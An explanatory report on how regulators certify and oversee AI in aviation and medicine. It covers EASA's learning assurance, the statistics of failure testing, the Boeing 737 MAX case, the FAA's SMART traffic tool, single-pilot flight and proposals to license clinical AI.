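Aviation Today (2021) reported on a substitute that EASA had begun to describe, called "learning assurance". It relies for proof on the data, the training and evidence that the model works on cases it has not seen, rather than on the code. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, which cover systems that assist people or work with them. Its Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03, from June 2026, extends the technical guidance to systems that run with little or no human involvement.

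The process starts with the operational domain. The maker of the landing system might declare it for use on paved runways in daylight, with at least five kilometres of visibility and a certain range of approach angles. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a guide by the blogger mefby to the concept paper's opening chapters, reports that EASA calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. A reviewer who cannot trace an output to a written rule can at least check whether the input fell within the conditions the maker planned and tested for.

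The maker then has to show that its data cover the domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one method EASA suggests, which is to divide the domain into cells and check that each contains enough data and that the model behaves stably there. The number of cells grows very quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions, such as sun angle, cloud and runway width, with ten ranges each, produce ten billion cells, and a million pictures would leave at least 99.99% of them empty. The maker then has to argue that the model will behave in the empty cells as it does in the filled ones, which is a large part of what the maker set out to prove.

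EASA also wants the training and test data to be independent. If pictures from one landing appear in both, the model can score well by recognising that landing. Generalisation tests estimate how well the model will do on new data from its domain. Robustness tests check that a small change in the input, such as glare or a smear on the lens, does not cause a large change in the output.

After approval, the operator would have to monitor the system against measurable indicators and record any deviation. EASA would not let a safety-related model keep learning in service, but its maker could retrain it on the ground and then take the new version through a controlled change process. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) similarly recommends that early systems use fixed models within a defined domain. The FAA treats models that learn in flight as a low-priority research topic.

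These proposals set out what a maker must prove but give much less detail on how to prove it. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that there are no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives. SAE and EUROCAE have been jointly writing an industry standard that might fill some of the gap. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) lists it as a draft in October, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

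The rules are also unfinished. The public comment period on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal, which will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation, was still to come. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA had planned to issue it during 2026.

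In the United States, the FAA agrees on criteria with each applicant separately and hopes to turn the experience into general policy. In its roadmap, it estimated that common methods for the most critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an FAA research report from June 2026, concludes that "significant advancements" in assurance and certification are still necessary. Its research ended in September 2024, so it may not cover some recent progress.

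Both FAA documents discuss a way around the problem called run-time assurance. A conventional program watches the learned model and hands control to a simpler backup if the model's output goes outside safe bounds. Engineers can then certify the monitor and the backup by the usual methods and set less strict requirements for the model. The FAA asks why, if the backup is safe, it shouldn't be used all the time. A plausible answer is that the backup is inefficient, for example because it turns away from other aircraft much earlier than necessary. The design works only if someone can define safe bounds that a conventional program can check. This is fairly easy for speed or altitude but much harder for whether the shape in a picture is really a runway.

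### How much testing can prove

For the most severe failures, a maker cannot replace these arguments with testing, because gathering enough data would take far too long.

If a system fails at a constant rate of *p* per hour, its chance of running for *n* hours without a failure is about e^(−*pn*). After such a run, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below the value at which the run would have had only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives *pn* ≈ 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in a billion per hour, the tester needs about 3 billion hours without a failure.

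The table applies this to a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, or 3 million hours in total.

| Failure class | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time the fleet would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Less than a day |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About five weeks |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

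A single failure during the test would raise the last requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The calculation also assumes that the test flights resemble later service and that nobody changes the system. Retraining a model changes the system, so strictly speaking the count of test hours starts again from zero.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about conventional software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. It is one reason aviation relies on development standards. The problem is worse for learned models because they can't fall back on those standards either. EASA says it will at first limit how critical an AI system's function can be. The arithmetic supports that caution, because testing can provide real evidence about minor and major failures but hardly any about catastrophic ones.

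Simulation can produce billions of hours of testing cheaply. However, it tests the model only in conditions that the simulator's designers thought of and reproduced accurately, and the failures that matter most may come from conditions they left out.

Mathematical proof would avoid the need to count hours. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how a program called Reluplex proved ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. These networks had about 300 neurons each, and Levy and Perl report that such proofs become impractical beyond a few thousand. A proof also needs a property that can be stated exactly as a formula, such as "turn left if an intruder approaches from the right", which rules out "recognise a runway".

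Levy and Perl prefer a statistical method. It makes many small random changes to an input, records the model's highest confidence score for a wrong answer each time, and fits a bell curve to those scores to estimate the probability of an error. On the small ACAS Xu networks, the estimates came within 1% of exact calculations. The method is useful for fairly common errors, but for errors as rare as one in a billion, the estimate depends on the far end of the curve, where the tester has no data. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a bell curve.

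### The Boeing 737 MAX

If engineers assign a failure to the wrong class, they can follow the remaining steps correctly and still put a deadly system into service. Critics of certification point to the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The system at fault was conventional software that worked as its requirements specified.

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. At steep nose-up angles, the engines tended to push the nose higher. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. The first version acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and needed signals from two kinds of sensor. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the stabiliser about four times as far, and dropped one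 of the two signals. After that, a fault in one angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, could trigger MCAS repeatedly.

Indonesia's accident investigators found that Boeing had classed an unintended activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software in normal flight as a major failure. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. Because of that classification, it could rely on a single sensor and did not have to do the detailed fault analysis required for hazardous and catastrophic failures. The permitted probability of a major failure is also 10,000 times that of a catastrophic one. Yet according to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

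Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, blame business pressure for the suppression of safety work on MCAS. Boeing told regulators that the system's good record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The MAX version differed in important ways, including that it relied on one sensor, while the tanker version compared two. In the language of AI assurance, Boeing used evidence from one operational domain to justify use in another.

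On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a miscalibrated sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The plane's flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. The FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. That December, the agency estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed.

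The next crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people. The crew cut power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required, but could not move it back by hand at such high speed. They restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Authorities around the world then grounded the MAX. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once per event and leave the pilots enough control to overcome it.

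In January 2021, the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in return for deferred prosecution. Most of the money went to airlines, and $500 million to the victims' families. In March 2022, a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, one of the two pilots and the only person charged. That September, Boeing paid $200 million to settle a separate claim that it had misled investors.

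In May 2024, a few months after a panel blew out of another MAX in flight, the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but federal judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. The department then reached a new agreement, worth about $1.1 billion, that allowed Boeing to avoid a trial. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he doubted that this served the public interest. Boeing had meanwhile accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in civil court and settled most of the families' claims. In the first case to reach a verdict, also in November 2025, a Chicago jury awarded $28 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant.

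Defenders of certification can fairly reply that Boeing did not follow a sound process, because its employees misled the regulator. A correct classification would have ruled out relying on a single sensor before anyone flew the aircraft. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and the FAA to review their assumptions about pilots. In 2024 the FAA also tightened its rules on system safety assessments. According to NIST's record, that change was meant to reduce the risks behind past accidents and the risks of new flight-control technology.

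Even an honest company could have made the same mistake about how quickly pilots would react. No test of the MCAS code would have revealed the mistake, since the code was working as specified. Kroll and colleagues point out more generally that accidents can happen when no component has failed. Makers of advisory AI systems face a similar temptation to class errors as minor on the grounds that a pilot or doctor will catch them, because they then need far less evidence. Reviewers should ask for measurements of how often people do catch such errors.

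### The cost of waiting

Opponents of a fixed standard argue that it delays systems that would save lives. The delay could be long. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve AI that acts under human oversight before 2035, or fully autonomous AI before 2050. Those dates look very cautious given how fast AI has improved. Certification has also traditionally considered only the harm a system could do when it fails, not the accidents it would prevent.

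The reply is fairly convincing for airliners, because scheduled flying is already so safe that waiting would cause few extra deaths. Makers can also introduce AI in less critical functions first and learn from the results. The FAA calls this the "safety continuum" and expects the most from scheduled passenger flights and less from experimental aircraft and drones. For small uncrewed aircraft, it suggests that Level D may be enough even for a system that could cause a loss of control.

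The reply is weaker for small private aircraft, which crash far more often than airliners. A system too unreliable for an airliner could still prevent many deaths there. EASA seems to have accepted part of this objection. According to mefby, the June concept paper proposes that a system with a demonstrated "net safety benefit" could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. An EASA board would decide, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. Makers could also collect evidence in "shadow operations", in which the system runs during real flights. These ideas would bring EASA slightly closer to weighing harm against benefit.

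A fixed limit is harder to set in medicine. At the sensitivity measured in Sweden's MASAI trial, two radiologists without AI miss about 26% of cancers. No screening model could miss cancers as rarely as airliners fail catastrophically, so a regulator who required this would approve no models, and radiologists would continue to miss about 26%. If the regulator instead required a model to find at least as many cancers as two radiologists do, the standard would again be human performance.

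An aviation-style limit makes more sense for software that controls a machine, such as an infusion pump or a radiotherapy device, because a working machine should almost never give a lethal dose. Kroll and colleagues cite the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s while operators and regulators discounted the warning signs. Makers of such devices now generally follow the international standard IEC 62304. Like DO-178C, it requires more careful development where a failure would do more harm, but it does not establish a failure rate.

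## The case for keeping a human professional in charge

Most professional bodies for pilots, air traffic controllers and doctors accept AI as an adviser, but want decisions to stay with a trained person who can reject the advice and is accountable for the result. On this view, neither a good safety record nor certification is enough to let an AI system act alone.

Supporters argue that people can handle situations nobody planned for, refuse bad instructions, and answer to victims. These arguments are separate, since a person could do one of these things without the others.

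### What a person adds

In January 2009, a US Airways jet struck a flock of geese shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The checklist for a double engine failure was written for an aircraft at cruising altitude, and the crew had time for only part of it. Captain Chesley Sullenberger switched on the backup power unit well before the checklist called for it, which kept the flight controls fully powered, and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. A model trained on records of earlier flights would have had almost no similar cases to learn from.

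People do not always cope with surprises. In 2009, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 lost their airspeed readings over the Atlantic, held the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and never recovered. All 228 people on board died.

The power to refuse matters when an instruction is wrong and someone close to the situation can see it. US regulations make the captain the final authority on operating the aircraft, so a captain can refuse a controller's instruction. A pharmacist can likewise refuse to dispense a dangerous dose.

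People can make the wrong choice, and for one narrow task, avoiding mid-air collisions, aviation gives a machine priority over a person. In July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were on a collision course above Überlingen in southern Germany. The airliner's collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, but a controller told the crew to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The cargo crew also descended, following their own system's instruction. The aircraft collided, killing 71 people. International rules now require pilots to follow the system when it conflicts with a controller, unless doing so would itself be dangerous.

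The argument about answering to victims would apply even to a system that never needed correcting. Unlike software, a doctor can explain a decision to a bereaved family, testify in court and lose a licence. Some philosophers fear that software creates a responsibility gap, in which nobody seems fairly to blame. Having a doctor sign every AI report gives patients someone to question or sue, but it prevents errors only if the doctor has the time and skill to check the report.

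### The FAA's SMART tool

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), the FAA's planning tool, is the largest recent example of AI advising people in aviation. In June 2026, the FAA announced a contract with the software company Air Space Intelligence for SMART and the larger traffic-management platform that supplies its data (*MODERN SKIES*, 2026). The contract costs $875 million over 12 years, according to Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026).

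Airlines and the FAA often plan from different data and on different timelines. According to the FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, they may discover a conflict only when flights are at the gate, taxiing or already in the air. The SMART tool uses about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where demand will exceed capacity and recommend changes to schedules and routes. For example, if it forecast that storms would block a route west of Washington at five o'clock, it might suggest rerouting some flights before takeoff.

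*FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) describes three stages of human review. FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington study the data and send recommendations to the agency's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities that run the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on them, and controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft.

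It is less clear what an individual controller may decline. Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, quotes a *New York Times* account in which controllers can "heed or ignore" the recommendations, but according to Pope, local managers make that choice. A controller can always turn an aircraft to avoid a collision, but that is a much narrower power than rejecting a traffic plan a manager has already accepted.

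The FAA began using SMART on 21 September 2026 for flights at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. On 10 November it extended the tool to the airspace of all 22 air route traffic control centres, which handle aircraft between airports. The agency said SMART had by then helped staff find better routes for 180 flights. The average saving per flight was 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel.

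That comes to about 30 hours of flying and 14,000 gallons of fuel in 50 days, or between three and four flights a day. The figures leave out any effect on other flights, so they do not show whether overall traffic moved faster. They also measure efficiency, and the FAA has not reported that SMART prevented any accidents, so even a small added risk would need a justification other than lives saved.

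### The objections and the FAA's answers

Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from northern Virginia, objected the day after the launch. Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'* (2026) reported that he wanted the FAA to end the programme and thought the agency was rushing it dangerously. He later spoke with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford. Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reported on 2 October that Beyer called it "a good conversation" and that it had eased some of his worries.

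More than two dozen other lawmakers wanted written evidence, and asked the FAA to pause SMART in a letter of 9 October (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They had seen no reports of safety evaluation or testing, and several sources had told them that frontline staff learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. They were also troubled by the choice of Washington, because 67 people had died there in January 2025 when an airliner and a military helicopter collided near Reagan National.

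The lawmakers asked whether anyone had signed a formal safety risk assessment, whether the FAA had skipped any review steps to meet the launch date, and how SMART performs in severe weather or with degraded data. Government guidance classes AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact", a category that requires testing before use, an independently reviewed impact assessment and training for operators. The lawmakers also asked whether the FAA had applied that guidance to SMART, and whether controllers could override a recommendation after local managers had accepted it.

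Four days later, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the tool. Johnsson (2026) reported in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* that the lawmakers feared the tool could "hallucinate safety-critical information". That fear fits generative AI best. The FAA has publicly described a forecasting tool, which can be wrong but does not normally invent facts in free text.

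The FAA's main answer is that SMART only helps with planning. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called it essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers remain in charge, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. Months before the launch, a participant in the project had similarly said that it was not focused on "safety critical functions" (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026, *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*).

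This is a good answer to the fear that software will steer aircraft into each other, but it does less to rule out indirect harm. A poor forecast could send more aircraft into one controller's airspace than that person can comfortably handle. The FAA's own fact sheet describes SMART as helping to keep aircraft apart, and if it does, a faulty version could presumably make that harder.

No safety evaluation of SMART appears to be public. Ryan and Pope noted that the FAA's announcement of the national expansion did not address the questions about testing and training. The lawmakers had understood that SMART would be evaluated for 90 days before any wider use, but the expansion came on day 50. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats called SMART "largely untested" and asked for its validation data. They also cited reports of possible reprisals against FAA staff who had questioned the tool's safety.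 The FAA said it would respond to the Democrats directly.

The controllers' union says the FAA did not consult it on the AI route tool's design, testing or implementation, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). Airlines had supported the contract in June. But days before the launch, they still could not find out whether they could opt out, according to a Politico report cited in Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026).

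Critics also pointed to the FAA's nationwide stop on departures on 13 November, which came three days after the expansion and lasted nearly five hours, but there is no evidence that SMART was involved. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency had ruled out the tool as a cause because it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. In testimony on 1 December, Bedford traced the trouble to communications equipment that a contractor tried to install in Arkansas on 21 October, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

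The FAA may have tested SMART thoroughly without publishing the results. But the FAA's defence relies on people to reject bad advice, and they can do this well only if they know when the tool tends to be wrong. Staff who heard about SMART a few days before the launch had little chance to learn this.

### Flying an airliner with one pilot

The dispute over crew size raises the same question, this time about replacing part of a human team. Airliners in the United States and Europe must have at least two pilots, and on long flights airlines add a third or fourth so everyone can rest. Airbus and the business-jet maker Dassault have promoted "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot monitors the aircraft alone during cruise while the other sleeps. Single-pilot operations would go further, with only one pilot on board.

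The manufacturers argue that the cruise is usually quiet and that automation can handle more of what might go wrong. A pilot who has slept in a bunk may also be more alert for the landing than one who has sat in the cockpit all night. In 2023, Airbus announced tests of a system that could divert an A350 and land it if the crew became incapacitated. Airlines would also save money, since two pilots could fly some routes that now need three or four.

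Pilots' unions, including the European Cockpit Association and the US Air Line Pilots Association, argue that the second pilot is a safety system. Two pilots check each other's actions and share the work in an emergency. A colleague woken from deep sleep needs time to become fully alert. Leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit is also a security risk. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board.

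EASA commissioned a study of both ideas from a group led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The study, which EASA published in 2025, found insufficient evidence that a one-pilot cruise would be as safe as flying with two, at least in present cockpits. The researchers were concerned about incapacitation, fatigue, grogginess after sleep, the loss of cross-checking and toilet breaks. This is weaker than a finding that such flights are dangerous, but aviation's rules require those who want the change to prove that it is safe.

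*An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations* (Bailey et al., 2017) describes a NASA simulator experiment in which airline pilots dealt with system failures in crews of different sizes. Pilots who flew alone had a much higher workload and rated safety as significantly worse, but they still overcame every failure.

Incapacitation is the easiest of these risks to quantify. Several aviation authorities use a "1% rule", which lets a pilot fly in a two-person crew if the chance of sudden incapacitation is at most 1% a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so that is roughly one in a million per hour. The rule assumes that incapacitation is dangerous only during about a tenth of the flight, mainly around take-off and landing, and that the other pilot fails to take over about one time in 100. Multiplying one in a million by 0.1 and by 0.01 gives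 one in a billion per hour, the limit for catastrophic failures.

With only one pilot on board, incapacitation is dangerous at any point in the flight. To stay within the one-in-a-billion limit, an automatic landing system could fail in no more than one in 1,000 such emergencies. A manufacturer could show this with 95% confidence by completing about 3,000 realistic test landings in a row without a failure. It is much harder to replace the second pilot's judgement in situations nobody thought to test.

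A Lufthansa flight in February 2024 shows both the value and the limits of automation. The co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet, and the autopilot kept the Airbus A321 steady for about ten minutes with no pilot in control. The plane diverted to Madrid and landed only after the captain got back into the cockpit and took over.

### Physician oversight of medical AI

In June 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' association, adopted the principle that AI should assist and not make decisions on its own. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) describes two sets of policies.

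Health insurers use AI to help decide whether to pay for treatment. The American Medical Association (AMA) opposes replacing a physician's review with autonomous or semi-autonomous AI, and wants a doctor with suitable expertise to review coverage decisions. It also wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind a refusal, and wants audits every year and whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly. In an AMA survey, 61% of physicians worried that AI was leading to more refusals, but the survey did not measure AI's actual effect on refusals.

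The other set concerns tools that advise doctors. The AMA plans to work with regulators, developers and specialist societies on standards for how these tools cite evidence, how developers validate them, and how well doctors can understand their output. This supports the argument for human authority, because a doctor who can see the evidence behind a recommendation is better able to reject it.

The AMA's policies guide its lobbying and do not bind hospitals or insurers. They also conflict with some current practice, such as the Utah pilot in which AI renews prescriptions. Doctors have a professional and financial interest in rules that require doctors. This does not make the AMA wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence that a doctor's review improves care. The AMA also lobbies to limit doctors' liability for using AI, which is in tension with the argument that a doctor should answer to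 the patient.

### When the person in charge cannot really decide

Critics of this position say the professional may be in charge in name only. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at the US insurer Cigna that flagged claims for refusal. Over two months, the company's doctors used it to reject more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool rather than AI, and that the reviews came after treatment, so no patient was refused care. Even so, a licensed doctor had formally made each decision, and 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical record.

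The pilots of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed had full authority too, but they lacked the information or the time to use it.

Supporters can answer that these are examples of bad oversight, and that employers and regulators could require better. The person deciding would need time to examine the case, information that does not come only from the AI system, and freedom to disagree without punishment. SMART does fairly well on the first condition, because it often works hours before departure. Its critics doubt that it meets the other two, given the short notice to staff and the reports of retaliation. The AMA's disclosure rules would help with information, but a doctor with hundreds of cases a day would still have little time to use it.

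Better conditions may not be enough, because people in experiments often miss a machine's errors even when they have time to look. The objection therefore seriously weakens any claim that human approval alone makes a system safe, but it weakens less the case for giving people real authority in tasks where they can show that they use it well.

### When no professional is available

A rule that requires a doctor can leave a patient with no care. This is a strong objection in places with few doctors, such as much of sub-Saharan Africa. The AMA wrote its policies for a country with many more doctors, and a poor country that copied them might block useful tools.

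The professional in charge does not have to be a doctor. At Penda Health in Nairobi, clinical officers with three years of training make the decisions, and a language model checks their notes. The patient sees a trained person who can examine them, and the AI adds a second opinion the clinic could not otherwise afford.

Doctors could also review cases remotely. Sub-Saharan Africa has 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, or one for about every 3,300. If each person had two consultations a year with an AI system and a doctor spent three minutes checking each one, every doctor would have about 6,700 reviews a year, which would take roughly 42 eight-hour days. That would be a heavy demand on doctors who are already scarce, but not an impossible one. Checking only the risky cases would take far less time, provided the system could identify them.

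Some patients would still have no professional available, like passengers who depend on Garmin's Autoland after their only pilot collapses. A sensible rule would let AI act alone when no professional can be reached in time and the system does better than no help. Regulators would have to watch how employers use this exception, because a hospital could cut its radiology staff and then cite the shortage as a reason to let AI read scans alone.

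## The case for licensing AI systems as clinicians are licensed

Medical examinations test only a sample of what a student knows, because they cannot cover every patient the student may one day treat. Senior doctors also supervise new doctors for several years, and a state board grants a licence that it can later withdraw. Supporters of licensing want AI systems that do open-ended medical work to follow the same path. A system would have to pass examinations and treat patients under supervision before it could work alone, and even then it could do only a defined set of tasks. Regulators would keep testing it while it was in use.

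Licensing would therefore allow AI to act without a doctor, which the AMA opposes, but only after results from supervised practice had justified it.

### How regulators approve medical devices now

In the United States, most AI medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which relies on similarity to an existing device. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. Devices in the highest risk class normally need premarket approval, for which makers usually run clinical trials.

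Some medical software goes through none of these routes. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains that the FDA often chooses not to enforce its rules on low-risk tools such as medication reminders. According to the National Law Review, the agency takes the same approach to some software for professionals, including a program that suggests one antibiotic for a doctor to consider when only one is clinically appropriate.

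In the European Union, makers of all but the lowest-risk medical devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment belongs to at least the second-lowest of four risk classes, and to the highest if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for most such software. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest.

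Both systems start from a stated intended use, and the maker tests the product on inputs that match it. This works for a tumour detector that receives only mammograms, but a patient using a medical chatbot may ask about a rash and later mention chest pain. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary of the FDA's thinking, adds that such a product can change after approval. Its maker may edit the standing instructions or the safety filters, or another company may update the language model inside it.

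### The licensing proposals

Several groups have proposed similar ideas. In 2025, Kerstin Vokinger and colleagues drew lessons for AI regulation from medical education. The same year, Oscar Freyer and colleagues at Dresden University of Technology argued in *Nature Medicine* that device rules assume a product is narrow, stays the same and leaves a person in control. According to EKFZ for Digital Health's *Autonomous AI Agents in Healthcare*, they see training and qualification like those of doctors as a long-term solution. For the next few years, they prefer voluntary pathways in which regulators rely more on results from real use and can return a product to the ordinary route if its maker misbehaves.

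Bakul Patel, who works on digital health regulation at Google, and David Blumenthal of Harvard proposed certification examinations, supervision by expert clinicians and periodic retraining for generative AI health tools. They called their plan "not a regulatory scheme but an oversight mechanism" (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*). The FDA could run it, or a new national board with public and private members could certify and decertify systems.

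*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) makes the closest comparison with medical licensing. This table condenses a version published by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

| Step | Human clinician | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Accredited degree and national examinations | Tests of defined competences |
| Supervised practice | Clinical training such as a residency | Pilot in approved health systems |
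| Scope | Permitted services, patients and independence | Permitted functions, patients and independence |
| Local permission | Hospital grants privileges and can suspend them | Hospital's AI committee does the same and can switch the system off |
| Later checks | Continuing education and periodic assessments | Yearly repeat of updated tests and reports on clinical results |
| Discipline | Board can fine, suspend or revoke the licence | Board can require changes, or suspend or revoke the licence |

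Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel (2026) apply the idea to AI that works with little or no supervision. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gave the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. An AI system would first have to match or beat the median recent candidate on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, which American doctors must pass, and on any relevant specialty examination. It would then see a set number of patients in the clinic while clinicians reviewed its cases. Its licence would last one or two years and might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe. The system would hand serious cases to a person.

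Bergman argues that AI assistants can never close a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, because they only help existing clinicians do more. This may underrate assistance, which saved radiologists a great deal of reading in the MASAI trial. But Bergman has in mind clinics that have no clinician for an AI to assist.

Supporters disagree about who should issue the licence. Bergman and colleagues want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developer fees. Its certificates would bind the states. Bressman and colleagues would leave discipline to state medical boards, with a federal body to keep their standards consistent. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a US think tank, would give the main role to the states but bar them from using the rules to protect the economic interests of human practitioners. In Congress, the Healthy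 Technology Act of 2025 would let AI prescribe drugs with a state's approval, but the bill has not left committee.

In an editorial accompanying the proposal by Bressman and colleagues, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called it a "clever thought experiment". Within a year, the FDA was asking the public about a version of the proposal.

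### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page paper with 26 questions. It cites Patel and Blumenthal, Bergman and colleagues, and Freyer and colleagues, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps makers get devices cleared. The FDA paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers to use these ideas.

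The FDA suggests rating each function of a device on two scales. One measures how directly and independently the function acts, in four steps:

- It gives information without pointing to an action, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
- It directs the user towards an action, such as going to an emergency department.
- It takes an action, such as prescribing, under a professional's supervision.
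- It takes the action on its own.

The other scale measures the harm a wrong output would cause if someone relied on it. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advice on adjusting long-acting insulin ranks high, and so does advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care, even though it is only information. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. EASA's levels of AI in aviation resemble the FDA's first scale, and aviation's failure classes resemble its second.

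A maker could not lower a product's rating by adding "talk to your doctor" to firm advice. The rating may be higher if patients use the product, since patients are less able than doctors to notice a wrong answer. Reviewers would also judge whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions to the patient.

#### Examinations

The first part of the assessment, which the FDA calls benchmarking, would test the finished product in the form its users will get. Good scores for the language model inside it would not be enough. The paper lists ten elements, and a maker would need to address only those that fit the product's use and risk.

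| Element | What testers would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety-critical recognition | Whether the device spots an emergency in time, without sending everyone to hospital |
| Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and to drifting off task, without refusing legitimate requests |
| Calibration and uncertainty | Whether stated confidence matches how often the device is right, and whether it defers to a clinician when it should |
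| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and patients with special needs |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions and a full list of possible diagnoses before settling on one |
| Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy, pressure on the user and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily |
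| Robustness | Repeated runs, reworded questions and long conversations |
| Patient groups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Agentic conduct | For systems that carry out tasks in several steps, planning within limits and stopping for human approval before an irreversible action |

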